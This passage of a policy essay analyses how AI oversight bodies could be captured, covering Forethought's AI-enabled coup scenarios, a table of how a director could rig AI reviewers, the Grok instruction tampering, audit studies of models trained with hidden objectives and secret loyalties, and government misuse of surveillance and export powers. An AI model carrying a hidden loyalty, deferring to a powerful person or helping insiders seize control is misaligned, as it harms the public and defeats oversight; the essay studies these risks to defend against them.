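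The search for the virus's origin has also stalled for lack of data. The WHO's scientific advisory group on origins reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Five years after the outbreak, the WHO could say openly that China was withholding this information but still could not obtain it.

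Trump ordered a second American withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in the partisan Canadian outlet Rebel News, cites the American government's account that the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The article adds that the United States also rejected the amended Regulations. The WHO has therefore lost its largest donor, partly because the United States thought it too deferential to a state that remains a member.

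### An AI inspectorate in the same position

An honest director of an AI inspectorate could choose badly without any bribe or threat. Suppose the inspectors have tested a model in a Chinese or American laboratory, found something alarming and asked for the training records, which the government says will arrive next week. If they publish their suspicion now, they may lose the records and the next visit, but if they say they have found no clear evidence of danger, other governments may relax.

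The inspectorate would find it harder than the WHO did to get evidence independently of the host government. The coronavirus spread to Thailand, where scientists outside the Chinese government's control could detect it. A dangerous model can stay inside one data centre, so the government that controls the building may control all the evidence. The inspectorate would need some information that the host can't easily withhold, such as records from chip suppliers, satellite images of large sites and protected reports from employees.

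A treaty could also take some decisions away from the director, for example by requiring the inspectorate to tell every member, on a fixed day, which requests a government had not answered. Officials would not have to decide whether to embarrass the host government, and the host would find it harder to treat a routine notice as a hostile act. In January 2020, other governments would have learned from such a notice that the WHO lacked the data to judge how the virus spread. But governments might agree to answer fewer kinds of question when they negotiate such a treaty.

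Missing data should also count against the party that withholds it. The WHO had nothing it could refuse China, but an authority that approves training runs could withhold approval until it received the records. This would work best against companies, since a government could order its laboratory to go ahead anyway. The other members would then have to decide whether to impose sanctions. If the rules treated missing records as a breach, members would at least not have to argue about what the records contained.

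Legal rights of entry would help the inspectorate, because a refusal would then be a visible violation rather than a delay in arranging visas. They would not guarantee entry, since nuclear inspectors had to leave Iran despite having such rights. The inspectorate could better protect its risk assessments by having different staff negotiate access. Tedros had to do both jobs. He needed Xi's cooperation when they met in Beijing, and two days later he had to tell the world how dangerous the outbreak in China was.

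## How could insiders take control of the authority or of a single approved developer?

Insiders who want to take control of an AI authority usually need colleagues to cooperate. A director who wanted to exempt a friend's training runs would need inspectors to sign the papers, engineers to change the settings and managers to ignore it, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. The most developed argument that AI will weaken this protection is about coups against whole countries, but much of it also applies to a central authority.

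### From obedient staff to hidden loyalties

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. They worry most about the heads of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers. They identify three risk factors: AI systems that serve as staff and are loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI capabilities.

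Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how plotters get around this. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a military coup succeeds once they believe other soldiers support it. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have won, and if nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes believable. A minority can succeed this way, and Davidson thinks 10% of an automated force would be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

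If AI systems replaced human staff, insiders could take control without having to persuade anyone to help them. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers win the argument by saying these would harm productivity. The system would later agree to give its successors a hidden loyalty, because doing so is not illegal. This could happen even if the managers had no plan to take control when they rejected the limits.

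In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the work required a lot of technical effort and the deception researchers had produced so far was basic and easy to discover. If AI took over the development work, however, a leader could order it to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Checks made when an army or agency bought a system might then come too late.

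Exclusive access to the most capable AI systems would give a leader more expert help than any opponent had. Developers are unlikely to release their strongest hacking or weapons-design capabilities to the public, and may restrict them even among employees. A chief executive or head of state might get around those restrictions by demanding full access on grounds of productivity or national security. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if AI systems were as efficient as the human brain by then.

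These risk factors reinforce each other, because obedient AI staff can build secret loyalties into other AI systems, and a large lead in AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional American government project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty into everything the project makes. The armed forces buy these products, and no outside organisation has good enough AI to discover the loyalty before Reeves uses military robots to surround the White House.

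### Rivals as a safeguard

Reeves's project is a single approved developer in all but name, and each step of his plan would be harder if he had competitors.

An engineer who objects to an order can resign and do similar work at another company, but if the law allows only one frontier project, the engineer has to leave the field or stay quiet. At MAGIC, the international facility that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed, anyone who broke a secrecy agreement to warn the public could also go to prison. These risks would fall hardest on the people most likely to refuse orders, so a leader would face less resistance to replacing staff with AI.

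Competitors also make secret loyalties in AI systems easier to detect. A rival with comparable AI can examine another company's systems, and a government can have systems from different companies monitor one another. A single project with a long lead would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so only it could audit its systems competently. Forethought points out that the AI systems doing the audit might have the same loyalty.

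Competition gives companies a reason to sell their best models, since they will otherwise lose customers to rivals. A sole developer could keep its best capabilities to itself without losing market share. The government and the army would also have only one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their AI systems at once.

Rival developers are an imperfect safeguard, because a head of state might demand special access from every company in the country. Forethought considers the risk serious even with several equally capable developers. It accepts that a single project could reduce other risks by ending the race between companies, spending more on safety and protecting model weights better. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce those other risks, and to divide authority within any project they create.

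### How far ahead must the AI be?

Forethought says all three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025. AI would have to replace the people who might refuse, and the leader's AI would have to be well ahead of what auditors and rivals had. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties will also improve, and if auditors keep up with developers, a leader may never get the chance to use an AI with hidden loyalties. Most routes to a military coup also require armies to have shifted much of their force to autonomous weapons.

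Capturing a licensing authority would take far less capable AI than defeating an army. A corrupt director needs only a series of wrong decisions about licences, and AI that can read an application and recommend an answer is enough for that. The most dramatic scenarios require AI far beyond everyone else's reach, which is a good reason to doubt them but not to dismiss the danger to a licensing body.

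### Would preventing coups make AI more dangerous?

One objection, raised in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that presented the report, is that preventing a human takeover could do more harm than good. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value but prevent a takeover by AI acting against human wishes, which would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is otherwise 30%, the human takeover destroys 10% for certain and avoids an expected loss of 30%. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should hesitate to prevent coups.

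Another commenter noted that this calculation assumes a coup is as likely to happen in place of a good outcome as in place of an AI takeover. Finnveden replied that a coup would mostly replace good outcomes. A coup leader has to trust AI to seize power for him, and can't easily use people to keep it under control, because most people oppose him. If the AI nevertheless hands him the power, it was probably following human instructions reliably, so an AI takeover was unlikely even without the coup.

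A further reply disputed this because AI with its own aims might keep a human ruler in place for as long as he was useful, and because people careless enough to allow a coup have probably neglected AI safety as well. Finnveden thought a coup leader with a big lead could also end the international race, but conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that could settle the question, and the 10% figure was only an assumption.

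A longer reply in the report's defence argued that most of the recommended precautions work against both dangers. Audits and protection against tampering, for example, hinder both disloyal executives and disobedient AI systems. Its one clear exception was a single centralised project, and its guess was that such a project would make a human takeover more likely and an AI takeover less likely. The objection is therefore weak against audits but much stronger against the advice to avoid centralisation.

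One commenter feared that leaders who took the warning seriously would install their own allies to supervise AI companies, and another described this as doing a coup before someone else does. An authority's director could similarly cite the danger of capture as a reason to dismiss officials who disagreed with him. Another commenter asked why developers train "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards and rarely refuse a request, since a plotter would want such models. Someone replying accepted that developers could plausibly manage without them, by adapting a model for a particular test and then deleting that version.

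### A licensing body with AI reviewers

Suppose an authority approves training runs, as the technical body would in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. Each applicant submits more code and data than the staff can read, so AI reviewers examine the material and recommend a decision, which a human officer signs. The director secretly wants one developer to do well.

| Step | Who could do it | Who might notice | Whose refusal would stop it |
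|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers replace most of the human examiners | The director, with the governing council's consent | Everyone | The council's |
| Someone changes the reviewers' instructions to favour the developer | The director, an engineer with access, or the company that supplies the model | Colleagues who can read the instructions and the record of changes | The engineer's, or that of a second person who must approve the change |
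| The reviewers recommend approval for the developer's runs | The AI reviewers, without further human help | Examiners who check the applications themselves | The signing officer's |
| New reviewers favour the developer without any instruction to do so | The director or the supplier, with AI doing most of the work | Auditors who can see how the new reviewers were trained | That of anyone who must approve the new reviewers before they start work |

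Replacing human examiners with AI reviewers would probably be popular, because applicants want quick answers and member states want a smaller budget. It also weakens the later safeguards. If an officer has to sign ten decisions a day instead of two a month, they have no time to study the evidence and must rely on the AI reviewer's summary. They could still legally refuse to sign, but they would seldom know when they should.

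A change to the instructions is the easiest of these steps to expose. Instructions to an AI reviewer are ordinary text, so a colleague could read them and see, without special expertise, that they favoured one company. Once the preference is in the reviewer's weights, investigators can't read it directly and have to infer it from the reviewer's behaviour. The authority should therefore require human approval before the new reviewers start work. It could also require several independent key holders to approve any use of its strongest powers, so that a biased recommendation could not take effect alone.

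A developer whose application fails would struggle to tell whether the authority had favored a successful rival, because it would see the decision on its own model but couldn't compare it with the rival's confidential file.

The authority's own testers might also fail to check AI models for bias towards its director. Policy Gradients, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the same problem in Washington. The executive branch has good reason to search AI models for bias towards the company that made them, but not for bias towards itself. The director's staff would probably be keen to catch a supplier that had rigged the reviewers, but much less keen to investigate the director, so somebody whom the director can't dismiss should commission that audit.

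### Insiders who used their access

Some people with powerful tools will misuse them for private reasons, as has happened at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government. In September 2013 its inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems. Several involved spouses or lovers. One employee targeted the telephone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003 with no valid intelligence purpose. He came under suspicion only after one of the women, who was in a relationship with him, told another government employee that she thought he was listening to her calls.

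In another case, a member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. A review of the search records found this four days later. Regular checks of such records help, but they depend on a reviewer willing to report a colleague.

Twelve cases in about a decade is a small number for such a large agency, although it includes only those that came to light. None was capture, because the employees didn't divert the agency as a whole from its purpose. But an AI authority's staff would be tempted by information much more valuable than an ex-partner's email, such as a developer's code or unpublished safety test results.

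An insider can change how an AI system behaves by editing its instructions, which takes less effort than years of spying. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process early that morning and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

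Users noticed within hours because the answers were absurd. A chatbot that was slightly kinder to one politician would have been much harder to notice, and an authority's reviewers could help a developer a great deal by approving its borderline applications a little more often. The xAI case shows that one person can get past a review process, but it is little evidence of how quickly anyone would discover a subtler change.

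An AI system may also favour a powerful person without being told to. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose because the model could identify its maker. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, cites such a case, without naming the model, to show that the danger is practical. If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there deliberately. An AI reviewer could similarly learn who runs the authority and start deferring to that person's known views.

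The failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shows that legal authority may give little power over an insider whom the staff support. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

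The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman shows that a governing council could have the legal right to dismiss a director and still fail to remove him if the staff, the money and the computers stayed with him. The episode was not the capture of a public body, and the board may have been wrong about Altman. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal.

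Human refusal can weaken oversight as well as protect an organisation. At OpenAI, employees refused to accept the board's decision to dismiss the chief executive, and so protected the person the board was supposed to oversee. With AI staff, the result would depend on whose orders the systems accepted after a dismissal. The council would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was if the systems obeyed whoever lawfully held the office, but if they obeyed the dismissed director personally, it would have no employees left to win over.

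### What audits can find

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI model has hidden objectives. The best-known test of such audits is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted would get high scores from automated scoring systems, even when users would not want those answers. For example, it predicted that recipes with chocolate would score higher, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

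Four teams who didn't know the objective then searched for it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This suggests access matters a great deal, but only one team had restricted access, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of a real system would not know.

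In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

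The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI system to generate many varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

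In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse than the best outside tools. This seems to contradict the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but the three successful teams in that experiment also had the training data, which none of the AuditBench tools provided. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their investigator, a small AI model, often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. An internal tool might be more useful to a skilled person.

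An authority would learn more from several audits that use different methods than from repeating the same one, because methods differ in which problems they reveal. Ordinary conversation revealed a model's excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 attempts, while a set of prepared test conversations revealed it in 41. Ordinary conversation was better at revealing a hidden concern with animal welfare, succeeding in 60 attempts compared with 37 for the prepared conversations.

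One of the hidden behaviours, expressing scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, would be especially awkward in an AI authority. In one version of the model with this behaviour, ordinary conversation revealed it in only 1 of 16 attempts, while two other tools each revealed it in 15.

These success rates don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a model. An investigator allowed ten guesses can succeed with nine wrong ones, but an official auditor would have to decide which suspicion to report. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator did worse with it. The rates may also be too high for real cases, because behaviours that researchers implant with narrow training can leave clearer traces than ones that develop more gradually. But a more capable investigator would probably find more.

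Loyalties that appear only in particular circumstances are even harder to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that black-box audits mostly missed them, though auditors did better when they knew whom the loyalty served. Auditors at an AI authority would have a short list of likely beneficiaries: the director, the leading member states, the supplier of the reviewing system and the largest developers. They could give the reviewing system identical applications under different companies' names and compare the decisions. This test would miss a beneficiary who wasn't on the list, or a preference that the test conditions didn't bring out.

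Auditors could learn more by examining how the authority's AI systems were trained. Forethought recommends giving them access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. It also suggests that developers take a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store copies in several safe places, so that anyone can check later whether the weights have changed. Auditors would still need the training records, because a fingerprint taken after training would not reveal a secret loyalty that an insider had already introduced.

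## How can a government turn AI oversight against opponents and rivals?

A government that controls the oversight authority can enforce the rules selectively, search monitoring data for material on its critics, or deny rivals abroad access to chips and models. An insider who rigs the authority's decisions has to hide it from whoever appointed him. The government often has less to hide, because it can lawfully choose the authority's leaders and give a respectable reason for each decision they make.

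Selective enforcement works best where the rules are strict and nearly everyone breaks them occasionally. Suppose ten developers each file a few late reports a year, and an official fines only the one whose chief executive criticised the president. A court will probably uphold the fine because the breach was real. Showing bias would require a comparison with the nine developers the official spared, and their files are confidential. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court held that defendants who allege selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before they can get a court order to see the prosecutors' files.

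Misusing monitoring data takes even less effort. An authority would hold interview notes, records of who works on what and perhaps developers' internal messages, and anyone who wanted to discredit a researcher could search them for an embarrassing remark. If a foreign company needs a licence to buy chips or use a model, officials may be able to deny it access without making a decision, by leaving its application unanswered.

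### Surveillance files and political targets

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt the American Communist Party and, later, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalists and opponents of the Vietnam War. In more than 2,000 operations, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, contacted employers to get people sacked and tried to provoke rival groups into violence. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a package containing recordings from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms and a letter he understood as urging him to kill himself. The public learned of the programme only after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971.

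The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, reported in 1976 that the FBI had targeted many people who had no connection with violence, and that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let agencies handle political intelligence. It also found that the Internal Revenue Service had built files on more than 11,000 people and groups between 1969 and 1973, and had started tax investigations for political reasons.

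COINTELPRO counts as capture because FBI leaders used police powers to suppress lawful politics for fifteen years. J. Edgar Hoover directed the bureau throughout, under presidents of both parties, so its own leaders captured it more than any ruling party did. The tax investigations are a better example of a government turning a regulator on its opponents.

Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence. That court has since recorded misuse of another database, which holds messages collected under Section 702. Congress added this provision in 2008 to let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The database also includes messages that Americans send them, and the FBI can search it for an American's name or email address if the search is reasonably likely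 to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

In an April 2022 opinion, the court recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of surveillance data. FBI staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of mid-2020, for suspects in the attack on the Capitol, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but government lawyers found that only eight of the search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence. A later opinion described a search for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief.

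Officials blamed most of the violations on confusion about the rules, and the targets came from both the left and the right. So the searches were widespread misuse, but they are weak evidence of capture by one faction. They do show how easily staff start running political searches when they have easy access to the data.

From 2021 the FBI required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, record their reason for searching for an American, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year, although one large cyber investigation had inflated the first figure. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American and barred political appointees from giving that approval. A proposal to require a warrant failed in the House in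 a 212–212 tie. An AI authority could easily copy these approval requirements, but they depend on supervisors who are willing to refuse requests.

### Dismissal at will

Officials can refuse orders more safely if nobody can sack them for it. American law long protected the heads of some agencies by letting a president dismiss them only for reasons listed in a statute, a rule called for-cause protection. For members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, the reasons were inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

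On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection against presidential removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. The FTC exercises that power because it writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. The majority overruled whatever remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected the commission, except the observation that the president's removal power need not extend to an agency with no executive power.

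An American AI regulator that could license training runs, inspect developers and fine them would closely resemble the FTC. Congress could still give its members fixed terms, but a president could order them to approve a friend's model and replace anyone who refused. Members of a purely advisory body that tested models and published its opinions might still be protected from removal, but probably not if the body could also compel developers to cooperate.

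The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank, is different because of its historical predecessors. On the same day, it ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A new AI agency has no eighteenth-century predecessor on which to base a similar exception. The effects may also reach staff below the leadership. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, noted that the majority made no explicit exception for civil service protections, though other precedents support them.

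Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gives the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). The majority argues that voters can hold a president responsible for an agency only if he controls it, and that officials free of the president often end up serving Congress. Hoover's career gives this argument some support, because several presidents hesitated to dismiss him, partly for fear of what his files contained. A president can also now remove the head of a regulator that has become too close to industry.

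The constitutional ruling removes the main legal obstacle to capture by a president, though it does not amount to capture by itself. An AI regulator would need other protections against the White House.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms forbade using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use", and the company refused. On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. His staff ordered its products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

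The government said it applied the label because Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic's defenders saw the label as punishment for disagreeing in public. R Street, a free-market think tank, points out that no American company had received it before.

Two courts have reached different results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, because that statute requires an adversary intent on sabotage or subversion and Anthropic was enforcing its contract in good faith. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judge also found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington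 upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough, even if Anthropic's intentions were noble.

Most developers train their models to refuse some requests. On the appeals court's reading, the Pentagon could arguably label many of these developers if it could justify a finding of significant risk. It would have wide discretion over which ones to label, and selective enforcement is hardest to prove under those conditions.

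A government may lawfully refuse to buy a product on the seller's terms. Making its contractors drop the product too goes further, and if the California judge is right about the motive, the Pentagon misused a security power against a critic. One dispute with one supplier is not a lasting diversion, though, and the Pentagon was acting as a customer rather than an overseer of AI. A licensing authority could do far more damage to a company it disliked, because it could stop the company from selling to anyone.

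### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how this might work. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everybody that night.

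David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's explanation for the controls (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and he linked this bypass to the operation of a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls after it refused.

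Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could check it because most of those models were publicly available.

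Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Critics suspected a vendetta, and Hegseth fed that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that it was unclear why the government had singled out the company.

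The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, yet covered foreigners from every country. It also questions whether a user who reads the model's answers has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the company's servers. The strongest reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on many such answers to give it some of the original's abilities.

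On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised officials expanded early access to important new models, staff to work beside government testers, and significant computing power for government research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made an open quarrel with the government especially damaging.

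The order is better described as a policy of uncertain legality than as capture, because it lasted only 18 days and officials lifted it after a technical fix, which is consistent with their stated reason. It still revealed enormous leverage, since officials used one letter to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people and obtain commitments that no statute required. Many of those commitments may be good for safety, and Anthropic itself wants the government to have power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. But R Street warns that any later administration can use the same tool against a company that becomes inconvenient. Two severe actions against one company in four months also begin a pattern that would count as evidence of capture if comparable companies continued to escape such actions.

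Foreign governments had a different reason to worry, because their companies and agencies lost access to the models without having done anything wrong. R Street expects this to persuade some countries to build their own AI. A central authority that answered to Washington would give foreign governments the same reason to stay out of it.

### The block on Britain's institute

A government can also deprive a foreign overseer of information by denying it access to models. The Trump administration did this when it kept Britain's AI Security Institute from seeing American models early, a block that ended in October 2026. Anthropic said the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch, so the block either began after that testing or had exceptions.

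The most defensible reason for such a block is security, because an unreleased model may have hacking abilities that a government does not want any foreign agency to have, even an ally's. A more critical interpretation is that the block gives Washington more control over which dangers the rest of the world hears about. A second tester matters most when the first has a stake in the result, and the American government has often said it wants its companies to win the AI race. But governments routinely restrict what their companies share with foreign agencies, and the episode shows leverage rather than capture.

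### An AI task force under the president

On 4 October 2026, days after the largest developers signed the voluntary White House accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

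Trump said the Super Intelligence Force would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter under which the group will study risks to banks, energy, water and other services, as well as civil liberties and the potential harm of excessive regulation. Democrats in Congress fear it will achieve too little. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public relations exercise.

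Its membership is a separate concern. Hegseth is a member while his department is still fighting Anthropic in court. One vice chair is Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, whom the president can now dismiss at will. Another is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* reports that intelligence agencies have also sought a larger role in testing advanced models. They have relevant skills, especially in cybersecurity, but they would learn about weaknesses that their own hackers might prefer to keep secret and use.

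The force's declared purpose is to advise the president, and it has no announced power to license or stop a model, so its serving him isn't capture. The risk lies in what it recommends. Under its charter, it will reportedly consider whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty could help defenders respond faster, but it would also give a federal office a running record of every laboratory's failures. If that office exercised executive power, the president could dismiss a director who refused to use the record against a critic.

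## Does concentrating AI secrets in one place make them easier to steal?

A federal record of every AI laboratory's security failures would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to a president who wanted to punish a laboratory. An authority that also held developers' code, chip locations or model weights would be a more valuable target. Supporters of centralisation reply that one well-guarded site is safer than several badly guarded ones. That may be true if a single approved developer replaced all the others. But an agency that monitored many developers would hold copies of secrets the developers still kept, so there would be more places to steal them from.

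### One site or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the leading Western projects merged. The merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and probably the protection of American security agencies. But it would attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more weak points than the separate projects, because some kinds increase with the number of staff and buildings. Forethought expects the model weights would be harder to steal but rivals would try harder, and it can't say which effect would be larger.

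The answer depends on how many targets there are and how likely each is to be robbed. To use invented figures, suppose five developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of losing its weights to a foreign state. The chance that at least one loses them in a given year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A merged project would be safer even if its prominence tripled the risk to 30%.

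The 41% figure assumes that breaches at different developers are unrelated. Developers share suppliers and software, so their failures would tend to coincide, and the true figure would be lower. The calculation also treats the theft of one developer's model as equal in harm to the theft of everything. If each developer knows something the others don't, a breach of the merged project would do more damage than a breach of any one developer.

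By contrast, a licensing agency that takes copies of all five models would create a sixth place to steal from, raising the chance of at least one theft to 47%. A theft from the agency would also expose all five developers. The agency could still reduce the overall risk by forcing developers to improve their security. If it halved each developer's risk to 5% and kept its own at 10%, the overall risk would fall to 30%.

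Forethought points out that a merged project's strong defences would shut out many weaker attackers, but China would have both the means to attack it and a stronger motive to do so. A merger would therefore probably do more to stop powerful AI from spreading to many groups than to keep it from China.

### The spies at Los Alamos

The United States built the first atomic bombs in a single secret programme, the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The programme concentrated most of its knowledge of bomb design at Los Alamos, a remote, fenced laboratory in New Mexico where censors read the mail. At least four people who worked there passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

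Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, gave away the most. He began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on the British bomb programme, and arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944. There he studied implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. In June 1945 he gave a courier, Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb that included its main components and dimensions.

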